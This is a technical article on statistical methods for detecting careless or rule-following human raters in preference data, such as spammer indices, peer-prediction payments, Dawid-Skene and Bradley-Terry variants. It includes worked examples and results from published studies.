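Ba and colleagues ask where the differences between labels come from. For a yes-or-no task, they model the log-odds that worker i says yes to task j as

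β₀ + wᵢ + tⱼ + (wt)ᵢⱼ,

where β₀ is a constant, w is the worker's general lean towards yes, t is the effect of the task, and wt is that worker's particular reaction to that task. Each of these three effects varies around zero, and the model estimates how much. The spammer index is the workers' share of the total:

spammer index = variance of w / (variance of w + variance of t + variance of wt).

When people respond to the tasks, most of the variation comes from t and the index is low. It rises when some workers lean much further towards one answer than others. In a simulation with 108 careful workers, the index was 0.013. It rose to 0.061 when the researchers added 12 spammers, four of each type their pattern test looks for (constant answers, repeated patterns and random guesses). In their face-matching experiments, the index was 0.166 on MTurk, 0.065 on Prolific and 0.079 among airport security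 officers.

They suggest treating an index of at least 0.10 as a warning, and multiplying the index by the number of workers to estimate how many may be spammers. That gives about 27 of the 160 workers on MTurk, close to the 29 that their pattern test flagged. The rule is loose. In their simulation, a tenth of the workers were spammers, but the index stayed below 0.10. The index responds mainly to constant answers. Raters who flip a coin or follow a length rule don't favor left or right overall, so they add little to the variance of w.

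Ba and colleagues look for individual spammers by fitting the model with and without each worker's answers and doubling the difference in log-likelihood. In effect, this measures how badly the model predicts that worker's answers. If the model gave each of a worker's 80 answers a 50 per cent chance, the worker would score 2 × 80 × ln 2, or 111, above the cut-off of about 102. All 12 simulated spammers exceeded the cut-off, though those who gave constant answers scored lower than the rest.

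On real data, this deletion test flagged far fewer people than the pattern test, but its flags were better justified. It flagged 6 workers on MTurk, 1 on Prolific and 4 airport officers. All 11 had below-average accuracy, and 10 of them were more than one standard deviation below the mean. Of the 52 people the pattern test flagged, 31 had below-average accuracy. Refitting the model for every worker is slow, so the researchers suggest using the pattern test first to shortlist workers.

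Face matching has right answers, so a worker whose answers the model predicts badly is probably making mistakes. In preference data, that worker could also be a careful rater with unusual tastes. And if many raters follow the same rule about response length, the model will attribute their choices to the items and predict them well.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

A developer can also use agreement to set pay, but paying for raw agreement gives raters a reason to stop reading. In the rubber-stamp example, a careful rater would earn 0.86 units per answer and a rubber-stamper 0.90. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who expects colleagues to accept nearly everything, and so has reason to mark even a weak paper as acceptable.

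Peer prediction is the study of payments that reward informative answers when nobody can check them. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) sets out a simple version for yes-or-no questions. A rater earns one unit for matching a peer on the same item and loses one if their answer to that item matches the peer's answer to a different item. The expected payment is

agreement on the same item − agreement across different items.

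This is the numerator of kappa. Two careful raters score 0.86 − 0.82, or 0.04, while the rubber-stamper scores 0.90 − 0.90, or 0. If every rater approves everything, both terms are 1 and everyone still scores 0. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the scheme to questions with more than two answers. It proves that no equilibrium gives raters a higher score than the one where everyone reports truthfully, and that truthful reporting scores strictly higher than any strategy that doesn't involve examining the items.

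Preference pairs complicate this because comparisons that share an answer are related. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses that relation to pay raters. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B has reason to think A is strong and B is weak, so they should expect one peer to prefer some third answer C to B, and another to prefer A to C. The scheme pays the rater when the peers' choices fit this pattern and charges them when the choices go the other way. If everyone always picks the first answer or flips a coin, the expected payment is zero. The paper tests the scheme on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 per cent received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half when everyone's answers were replaced with random choices. Raters don't have to judge the same pair, but each prompt needs at least three answers.

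Raters can still earn money with a shared surface rule. In the length-rule example with shuffled sides, agreement across different pairs is 50 per cent, so two careful raters earn 0.18 per pair and two length-rule raters earn 0.50. A lone length-rule rater among careful ones earns 0.09 per pair, half the careful rate, but earns more per hour if they work more than twice as fast.

Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme that pays a rater for each pair of answers that the rater and a peer rank in the same order. They prove that truthful ranking is a rater's best choice if the others are truthful and a peer is always more likely to agree with the rater's honest view of a pair than to disagree. But raters could earn as much by all submitting the same fixed ranking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each rater, so that raters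 can't coordinate by position. Under those conditions, only truthful ranking and its exact reverse earn the maximum. However, the proof assumes that raters rely only on their impressions of quality. Shuffling doesn't change an answer's length, so raters can still coordinate on length unless the rephrasing evens it out.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address a shortcut that raters may share, which is copying a chatbot's answers. The developer first gets a chatbot to label the items, then calculates the penalty for each item only from other items that the chatbot labelled the same way. Raters who copied that chatbot tend to give the same answer to all those items, so their reward and penalty nearly cancel.

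The same approach should work for length if the developer groups pairs by which side has the longer answer. A rater who follows a length rule would then score zero, while careful raters would score 0.16 instead of 0.18. Zhang and colleagues did not test a length rule, but they simulated three other kinds of cheater on a preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some gave the most common label 90 per cent of the time. Each kind replaced up to a fifth of the raters. The table shows how often a real rater outscored a simulated cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Dawid-Skene is a latent-class model that estimates each rater's error rates.

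| Score | Preference data, average | Preference data, level reached in 90% of runs | Toxicity labels, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Agreement beyond chance, grouped by GPT-4's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

In the worst runs on preference data, cheaters got higher ungrouped scores than real raters. This is unsurprising because GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other. A rater who pasted every pair into GPT-4 could therefore have earned more than an expert.

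The test favoured the grouped score because the cheaters and the developer used the same model. When they used different models, much of the relation often remained after grouping. Dawid-Skene often did better when nobody copied a chatbot. Some of the real raters may have been careless, which would lower every figure in the table.

### How much raters agree in practice

Published agreement figures for preference data vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some researchers remove disagreements first. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *TaP* (2025) used three Chinese-speaking doctoral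 students as raters, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Several of these papers report weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones.

| Data | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | 56%; alpha 0.12 |
| Anthropic pairs, relabelled | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| MultiPref | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
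| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Chinese-language pairs | Nearly 80% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.89 |

The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could also answer "no preference", which lowers raw agreement. Their agreement was about the same when they scored each answer separately and the researchers derived preferences from the scores (a weighted kappa of 0.38), so comparing answers in pairs did not make their judgements more reliable.

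The 0.89 is not comparable with the other figures. Each pair had three to five raters, and Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Filtering like this can produce agreement even when raters answer at random. If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale and for pairs with fewer raters, but it still raises agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after similar filtering and the removal of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Some of that rise may reflect better raters, but the figures don't show how much.

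Low agreement doesn't imply that many raters are careless. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68 per cent of the time, and two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would agree no more often than that. High agreement can have a bad cause, such as raters secretly using chatbots, since language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time.

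### How much overlap the tests need

Bad raters are harder to spot when careful raters agree less with each other. Careful raters agreed on 56 per cent of pairs when comparing persuasive arguments. At that rate, it takes about 625 comparisons, instead of 70, to separate a coin-flipper from them by three standard errors.

Many datasets have far fewer pairs per rater. Each of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged about 40 pairs, sharing each pair with one other student. With that few pairs, the 9-point gap between a length-rule rater and a careful one is only 1.2 standard errors. HelpSteer3-Preference averages roughly 20 to 30 pairs per rater, though prolific raters will have judged many more. With 1,000 raters, HelpSteer2 rarely gave several people the same set of items. None of these tests is possible when a dataset has only one label per pair.

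Adding raters to a pair helps less than adding pairs, because everyone who judges a pair sees the same two answers. If the longer answer is better, a length-rule rater will probably agree with all the others. With three other careful raters on every pair, finding the length-rule rater takes about 150 pairs, or 450 comparisons instead of 270. Zhang and colleagues' preference data barely meets this requirement, with about 180 pairs per rater and four labels on each pair. Even with unlimited other raters, finding the length-rule rater would take about 90 pairs.

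A developer who controls the assignment can therefore give every rater the same set of about 100 pairs, scattered among their other work. Adding a few pairs where most raters prefer the shorter answer would expose raters who always pick the longer one, as gold pairs of that kind do, unless most of the pool follows the same rule.

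## What can latent-class models find?

An agreement score counts a match with a careless rater as much as a match with a careful one. A latent-class model avoids this by jointly estimating the right label for each item and how each rater's answers depend on that label. Dawid and Skene (1979) published the best-known version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

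### The Dawid-Skene model

The model supposes that every item has one true label t, and that a share π(t) of all items has that label. When the true label is t, rater j gives the label k with probability Cⱼ(t, k). These probabilities make up the rater's confusion matrix, written here with one row for each true label. The model also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of the labels that one item received is then

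P(labels) = Σ over t of [π(t) × product over raters of Cⱼ(t, yⱼ)],

where yⱼ is the label that rater j gave. Fitting the model means finding the shares and matrices that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximising the likelihood.

We know neither the true labels nor each rater's matrix, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the two. It works out the probable true labels from the current matrices with Bayes' rule, then uses those labels to re-estimate the matrices by counting.

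The expectation step calculates the probability that item i has true label t:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) × product of Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels.

The maximisation step then counts as if those probabilities were fractions of items:

Cⱼ(t, k) = (sum of γᵢ(t) over the items that rater j labelled k) / (sum of γᵢ(t) over all the items that rater j judged),

π(t) = the average of γᵢ(t) over all items.

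A round of these two steps never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". It also needs a first guess at the true labels, usually based on the raters' votes.

### One pass by hand

Suppose three careful raters and one rubber-stamper each judge 14 answers as good or bad. The careful raters all approve the same four answers and all reject another four. Of the remaining six, each pair of careful raters approves one that the third rejects, and each careful rater approves one that the other two reject. The rubber-stamper approves all 14.

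A latent-class model can use the share of approving votes as its initial estimate of the probability that an answer is good. If only one of three careful raters approves an answer, a rubber-stamper's approval turns the 2–1 rejection into a tie, so the estimate starts at 0.5.

The maximisation step comes first. The starting probabilities add up to 8.75 good answers and 5.25 bad ones, so π(good) is 8.75/14, or 0.625. The first careful rater approved answers whose probabilities add up to 6 good ones and 1 bad one, so this rater approves 6/8.75, or 69 per cent, of good answers and 1/5.25, or 19 per cent, of bad ones. The other two careful raters have the same rates. The rubber-stamper approves 100 per cent of both good and bad answers.

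The expectation step updates the answers. For one that a single careful rater approved, the two products are

good: 0.625 × 0.69 × 0.31 × 0.31 × 1 = 0.041

bad: 0.375 × 0.19 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 1 = 0.047

and the probability that it is good falls to 0.47. The last factor in each line belongs to the rubber-stamper. It is 1 in both, so the rubber-stamper's vote no longer has any direct effect.

| Careful raters who approved | Number of answers | Probability good at the start | After one pass | When the algorithm settles |
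|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the final estimates, half of the answers are good and each careful rater is right 83 per cent of the time. The rubber-stamper's votes distorted the first guess, but later rounds removed the distortion.

### Raters with identical rows

The rubber-stamper's matrix has two identical rows. This is the pattern described earlier for raters who ignore the truth, but with the true labels down the side of the table instead of across the top.

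Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turn the pattern into a score. With two labels, let α be the share of good answers that a rater approves and β the share of bad answers that the rater rejects. The spammer score is

S = (α + β − 1)².

The score is 0 for a rater with identical rows and 1 for a perfect rater, so a low score is a bad sign. The careful raters above score (0.83 + 0.83 − 1)², or about 0.43. The rubber-stamper has α = 1 and β = 0, and scores 0. Unlike the rubber-stamper's accuracy, this score does not rise when most answers deserve approval.

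Squaring α + β − 1 hides whether a rater does better or worse than chance. A rater who gets 20 per cent right on both kinds of answer scores 0.36, the same as one who gets 80 per cent right. Raykar and Yu do this on purpose, since the EM algorithm can in effect reverse an inverted rater's labels and use them. An analyst can find inverted raters by checking whether α + β − 1 is negative before squaring it. The same paper extends the score to more than two labels by measuring how far apart the rows of a rater's confusion matrix are, and to rating scales by checking α and β at every cut-off on the scale.

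Nearly identical rows appear in real data. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, used labels from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide whether a phrase introduces something new to a text or refers back to something earlier. Seven players had confessed to spamming. In the Dawid-Skene matrix for one of them, the label "new" had a probability between 0.92 and 1.00 in all four rows. "New" was also the most common right answer, so this strategy produced many correct labels. The median confessed spammer was right 55 per cent of the time. The best spammers were right about 74 per cent of the time and the weakest of 19 established good players about 59 per cent, so no cut-off on accuracy could have separated the two groups.

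Few estimated scores are exactly zero, so an analyst still has to choose a cutoff. Raykar and Yu recalculate every score on 100 random resamples of the data and rank raters by the lower end of the resulting interval, which keeps a rater from ranking highly on a few lucky labels.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes a later algorithm that removes spammers while fitting the model. It starts with a mild assumption that every rater has identical rows. The assumption weakens for raters whose labels contradict it and strengthens for the rest, until the algorithm drops those remaining raters. In simulations with 5 good raters, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, it caught almost 90 per cent of the spammers, compared with about 40 per cent for running plain EM and flagging everyone with α + β − 1 within 0.05 of zero. The simulated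 spammers all answered independently of one another, which is the easy case, as the example below with a shared length rule shows.

### MACE, GLAD and the difficulty of items

A full confusion matrix has many numbers to estimate, and later models use fewer. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes one such model, designed for paid crowd work. Each rater has a credibility θ. On each item, the rater gives the true label with probability θ and otherwise spams, drawing a label from a fixed personal distribution, which might be "approve" every time. With two labels, α + β − 1 equals θ, so the spammer score is θ². For the confessed spammer above, MACE estimated a credibility of 0 and a 99 per cent probability of choosing "new" when spamming. Because θ cannot be negative, the model cannot represent an inverted rater. It also treats every mistake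 as spam, even a sincere confusion between two similar labels.

GLAD, from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds the difficulty of the item. As Goh and colleagues give the formula,

P(rater j labels item i correctly) = σ(aⱼ × bᵢ),

where a is the rater's ability and b is larger for easier items. A coin-flipper has a = 0. The model helps when careful raters disagree because a pair is close, which Dawid-Skene can only put down to bad raters. But GLAD has one ability per rater rather than a row for each label, so a rubber-stamper can come out as fairly able when most answers deserve approval. Left-or-right choices with shuffled sides largely avoid this problem.

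Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine the two ideas. Their model gives each rater a separate accuracy for each of the two true labels. It gives each item a difficulty, a parameter for how sharply it separates able raters from weak ones, and a chance of guessing right. They argue that Dawid-Skene adjusts well for raters but does not reproduce the pattern of votes in real data. In one of their test cases, five dentists read the same X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little and differed widely in how often they found decay, although none was an obvious spammer.

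Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority vote on four datasets. Nearly every method did equally well on two of them, and the table covers the other two. The first contains 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with ten MTurk labels each. The second is the Phrase Detectives data, with 5,892 items. The six models did not include GLAD, but two of them include item difficulty.

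| Method | Accuracy, sentence pairs | Accuracy, Phrase Detectives | Correlation of estimated with true rater accuracy, Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| One matrix shared by all raters | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.89 | Too sparse | Too sparse |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Dawid-Skene, raters pulled towards the average | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
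| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 0.93 | Too sparse | Too sparse |

Modelling the raters individually is what helps. On the sentence pairs, the four models that do so did not differ significantly from one another.

The model in the fifth row pulls raters towards the average, which is normally good practice when each has few labels. Paun and colleagues suggest that it failed on Phrase Detectives because the players formed two populations, a few careful people who supplied most of the labels and a crowd of much weaker ones, and an average over both described neither. A preference dataset with some degenerate raters would have a similar mix, so an analyst looking for them should be wary of this model or let it have more than one average.

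All of these models work poorly when items have only one or two labels. A common remedy, which Goh and colleagues describe, is to train a classifier on the items and add its predictions as one more rater. They found that their own method of weighting the classifier against the raters did better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD on image data. In preference data the extra rater would be a reward model, and if it had learned to favour longer responses, its predictions would agree with the raters who choose by length.

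### How the coding of labels decides what the model sees

The choice between left/right and longer/shorter labels matters even more here than it did for kappa, because the same model gives opposite results for the same raters under the two codings. This follows from the formulas, as an example shows.

Seven raters judge the same pairs and see the answers in the same order. Three are careful and right 80 per cent of the time. The other four always pick the longer answer, which is better in 65 per cent of pairs. The sides are shuffled from pair to pair, so the longer answer is on the left half the time.

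When the labels are left and right, the analyst hopes that the hidden label will be the side of the better answer. In that case, each length-rule rater is right 65 per cent of the time. But four independent raters with that accuracy would all agree on only 0.65⁴ + 0.35⁴, or 19 per cent, of pairs, and the four length-rule raters agree on every pair. The model fits the labels much better if the hidden label is the side of the longer answer. The length-rule raters then match it every time, and the careful raters match it 59 per cent of the time.

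The average log-likelihood is about −4.4 per pair on the first reading and −2.7 on the second. Over 100 pairs, the observed labels are about e¹⁶⁶ times as probable on the second reading, so the algorithm labels the longer answer as better in every pair. It gives the length-rule raters a spammer score of 1 and the careful raters (0.59 + 0.59 − 1)², or 0.03. A developer who removed the low scorers would therefore remove every rater who had read the answers.

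The length reading can fit better even when the length-rule raters are a minority. With two of them and five careful raters, it fits better by about 0.25 per pair. An algorithm that started from the majority's choices would probably still settle on the quality reading, because that is a local peak near the starting point. A more thorough search for the best fit would do worse, because it would find the length reading.

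When we record the same choices as longer or shorter, the four length-rule raters answer "longer" every time. Both rows of their matrices are therefore identical, and their factors cancel, as the rubber-stamper's did. The three careful raters then determine the hidden label and score 0.36, while the length-rule raters score 0.

This works only if the algorithm starts from suitable values. If it starts from a strict majority vote, "longer" wins every pair by at least four votes to three. The first maximisation step then has no data to fill the row for pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and the algorithm never recovers. If it starts from the share of votes, as in the example worked by hand, a pair starts at 4/7 for "longer" when all three careful raters chose the shorter answer, and at 1 when they all chose the longer one. Only the careful raters cause these differences, so the algorithm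 can use them.

A position rule behaves the other way round.

| Four raters out of seven who share a rule | Coded left/right | Coded longer/shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Always the left answer | Constant, so identical rows | Perfect agreement, which can pass for the truth |
| Always the longer answer | Perfect agreement, which can pass for the truth | Constant, so identical rows |
| Always the answer with a list | Perfect agreement, which can pass for the truth | Perfect agreement, which can pass for the truth |

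A lone rule-follower does less harm but is easier to miss. Among many careful raters, one who follows a length rule scores (0.65 + 0.65 − 1)², or 0.09, under the left/right coding, much like a weak but honest rater. The same rater scores 0 under the length coding. An analyst can fit the model once for each feature that raters might be following and compare the scores. A rater whose score drops to zero under one coding is probably following that feature.

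### Sorting raters into types

Another way to handle shared rules is to write them into the model. Instead of giving every rater a free confusion matrix, the analyst lists the kinds of rater that might exist and estimates which kind each one is. With four types, a rater may be honest, follow the position rule, follow the length rule or choose at random. Bayes' rule gives

P(type | choices) ∝ share of raters of that type × P(choices | type).

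Only the honest type's choices depend on the hidden label. The EM algorithm now estimates the raters' types along with the true labels.

The two raters from the regression example each judged 200 pairs and picked the longer answer 160 times. Rater X picked the better answer 144 times and Rater Y 112 times. Suppose honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time, rule-followers obey their rule 95 per cent of the time, and both raters picked the left answer in half of the pairs. The table gives the log-likelihood of each rater's choices. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

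| Type | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −122.3 | −166.6 |
| Length rule | −128.0 | −128.0 |
| Random | −138.6 | −138.6 |
| Position rule | −304.7 | −304.7 |

If 85 per cent of raters are honest and each of the other types makes up 5 per cent, the odds are about 5,500 to 1 that Rater X is honest rather than a length-rule rater. Rater Y almost certainly follows the length rule. These results agree with the regression, but the calculation assumes we know which answer is better. In practice, the model has to estimate that from the same raters.

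Including rater types also solves the problem of the four length-rule raters. The length type predicts their choices, so the model no longer has to explain their agreement with a hidden label. If they always follow the rule, the quality reading now fits better than the length reading by about 0.8 per pair, even in the left/right coding.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on having the right set of rater types. The model above has no type for someone who always picks the answer with a list. If one such rater were right 60 per cent of the time, the random type would fit best, which would do little damage. But if there were several, the model could again classify them as honest raters with an unusual truth. Assigning each rater to a single type also hides mixed behaviour, such as Rater X's tendency to prefer longer answers.

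### When the estimates can be trusted

These models need enough raters to label the same items. If two raters each give every item one of two labels, there are four possible combinations of votes. Their frequencies add up to one, so only three are independent. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns (α and β for each rater, plus the share of good answers), so many different solutions fit equally well. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. A rubber-stamper or coin-flipper doesn't count towards the three, because their labels contain no information about the truth.

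Each rater also needs enough labels. The median Phrase Detectives player judged 13 items. Even if the analyst knew every true label and the 13 items were split evenly between the two labels, a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time would have an α + β − 1 of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.22. Raykar and Yu found that EM and their own method recovered the true labels about as well as majority vote when each simulated rater judged only a few items. Majority vote seemed to do better than either when one of the two labels was rare, since there were too few examples to estimate the rare label's row. This is a concern for thumbs-up data in which most answers are good.

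The second requirement is that raters' errors be independent given the true label. Raters who use the same length rule violate this, as do raters who paste their pairs into the same chatbot. Difficult pairs violate it more mildly, because careful raters tend to make mistakes on the same ones. GLAD and the model by Han and colleagues are designed for this milder case. When raters share a rule, collecting more labels only makes the wrong solution look more certain.

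Finally, honest raters have to be right more often than wrong, and the analyst has to build that assumption into the algorithm. Every solution has a mirror image with the same likelihood, in which all the true labels swap and good raters become inverted ones. Starting from the raters' votes usually leads to the sensible version. Han and colleagues instead require α + β to exceed 1 for every rater. That rules out the mirror image, but it also rules out inverted raters, whose estimates would end up at the boundary and make them look like spammers. Paun and colleagues choose between the versions using a few items whose answers they know, about five for each label. Gold questions could serve the same purpose in preference data, and if the longer answer is wrong in half of them, they could also expose a solution that tracks length instead of quality.

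### Reliability estimates from MultiPref and HelpSteer2

The most direct use of Dawid-Skene on preference data is Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang, Zong and colleagues describe in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). They fit the Dawid-Skene model with three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and discard the pairs whose most probable true label is a tie. They then train a language model on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

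In MultiPref, 227 raters supplied about four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, or 184 labels per rater on average. Huang and colleagues define a rater's reliability as the chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three true labels (the mean of the confusion matrix's diagonal entries). Mean reliability was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A long tail of raters scored below 0.4. The researchers looked into these raters and concluded that most had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

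That explanation is plausible, but the tail is also where degenerate raters would be. If all three rows are identical, the diagonal entries add to 1, so the reliability is one third whatever rule the rater follows. Someone who always chose A would get 0.33, even though A won the simple vote in 60 per cent of the pairs. A low score based on a few labels can't distinguish this person from a careful rater who had bad luck.

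The reliability figure also depends on how a rater uses ties. A rater who recognises the better answer 90 per cent of the time but never declares a tie scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or 0.6, which is below the average. A length-rule rater who is right on 65 per cent of the pairs with a winner would score 0.43. That score would rise if several others followed the same rule, because the labels record only which answer won, not which was longer.

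HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every record as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on up to six. Reliability across the six positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The positions also differed in how generous the scores were and how large the gap was between the two answers' scores. The researchers take this as evidence that the positions capture real differences in rating behaviour. But around 1,000 people rated HelpSteer2, so each position mixes many people's labels and can't be used to identify any individual. The differences might come from how the dataset orders its labels.

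Huang and colleagues tested whether the method improves training by applying it to DPO and two relatives, SimPO and IPO, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The next table shows how often the trained models beat an older GPT-4 on two benchmarks, first with ordinary voting and then with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Data and training method | Llama 3, AlpacaEval | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
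|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
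| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Including AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate, RGPO raised 32 of 36 results and lowered 4. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gains need careful interpretation, because ordinary SimPO on HelpSteer2 had cut Llama 3's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 per cent to 6.1 per cent. With RGPO, the score still fell, but only to 26.1 per cent.

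Huang and colleagues also tested the method with each of its two parts removed, training Llama 3 on MultiPref with DPO. Without the reliability estimates, the Arena-Hard score fell from 46.6 to 42.5, below plain DPO's 43.7. Without the extra weight on agreed pairs, it fell only to 45.4. The weights may matter less because they vary little. Under the published formula, a pair that splits four equally reliable raters 3–1 still counts about two thirds as much as a unanimous one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the labels and pairs that the Dawid-Skene step selects.

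That step discards many more pairs than ordinary voting does. Ties rose from 12 to 29 per cent of MultiPref and from 12 to 32 per cent of HelpSteer2, which left 19 and 23 per cent fewer pairs to train on. Some or all of the gain might come from dropping contested pairs, which a developer could do by counting votes, without estimating anyone's reliability. RGPO scored 46.6 on Arena-Hard, against 45.2 for a simpler filter that removed labels whose raters had said they were unsure or guessing, but that filter removed only 4 per cent of the labels. A closer comparison would discard as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the narrowest votes.

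Huang and colleagues also didn't add any raters known to be degenerate, so their results don't show whether the method would find one. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with simulated cheaters, which apparently used the same MultiPref pairs. In that experiment, Dawid-Skene scores separated real raters from cheaters only modestly better than chance.

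## Can answer quality and rater reliability be estimated together?

Dawid-Skene gives every pair its own hidden label and treats these labels as unrelated. Ranking models with rater parameters instead give every answer a score, as Bradley-Terry does, and estimate the scores and the raters' reliability from the same comparisons. If one rater compares answers A and B and another compares B and C, both choices affect B's estimated score. An analyst can therefore check raters against each other even if they never judged the same pair, as long as each answer appears in several comparisons.

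### Three ways to add a rater to Bradley-Terry

Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B). Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Horvitz published in 2013, treats each rater's choices as a mixture of right-way-round and reversed ones:

P(rater prefers A to B) = η × σ(d) + (1 − η) × σ(−d).

A rater with η = 1 follows the scores, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference.

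The earlier formula σ(β × d), which gives each rater one reliability parameter, is the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model from *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019).

Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous model differ most on pairs where one answer is obviously better. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs and judges the rest properly has η = 0.9 in Crowd-BT. When the quality gap d is 1, Crowd-BT predicts that this rater picks the better answer 68 per cent of the time, and the heterogeneous model predicts the same with β = 0.78. When d is 5, Crowd-BT predicts 89 per cent and the heterogeneous model 98. Crowd-BT therefore suits a rater who sometimes answers without reading, while the heterogeneous model suits one who reads the answers but misses fine differences.

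FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, allows for a rater who sometimes follows an irrelevant feature:

P(rater prefers A to B) = w × σ(d) + (1 − w) × σ(b · x).

Here w is the share of pairs that the rater judges on quality. Each entry in the list x is 1 if only A has a given feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. The matching entry in the list b is the rater's sensitivity to that feature. A rater who always clicks left has w near 0 and a large entry in b for the left side.

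Crowd-BT gives that rater an η of about 0.5 and correctly ignores their labels. FactorBT is more useful when a rater clicks left blindly on only some pairs. Whenever such a rater picks the right-hand answer, they must have judged the pair, so FactorBT gives that choice the same weight as a careful rater's. It gives less weight to their left-hand choices, some of which are blind.

### A length rule in each model

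Suppose careful raters pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time on every pair, the longer answer is better in 65 per cent of pairs, and the interface shuffles the sides. If the scores are right, the first two models give these estimates:

| Rater | Picks the better answer | η in Crowd-BT | β in the heterogeneous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Always the longer answer | 65% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
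| Always left, or a coin flip | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inverted | 20% | 0 | −1 |

The length-rule rater gets the same η as someone who reads half the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Both models treat these two raters' labels as weak evidence of quality and cannot distinguish between the raters. If many raters follow the rule, the quality scores start to reflect length, and the length-rule raters look more reliable than the careful ones.

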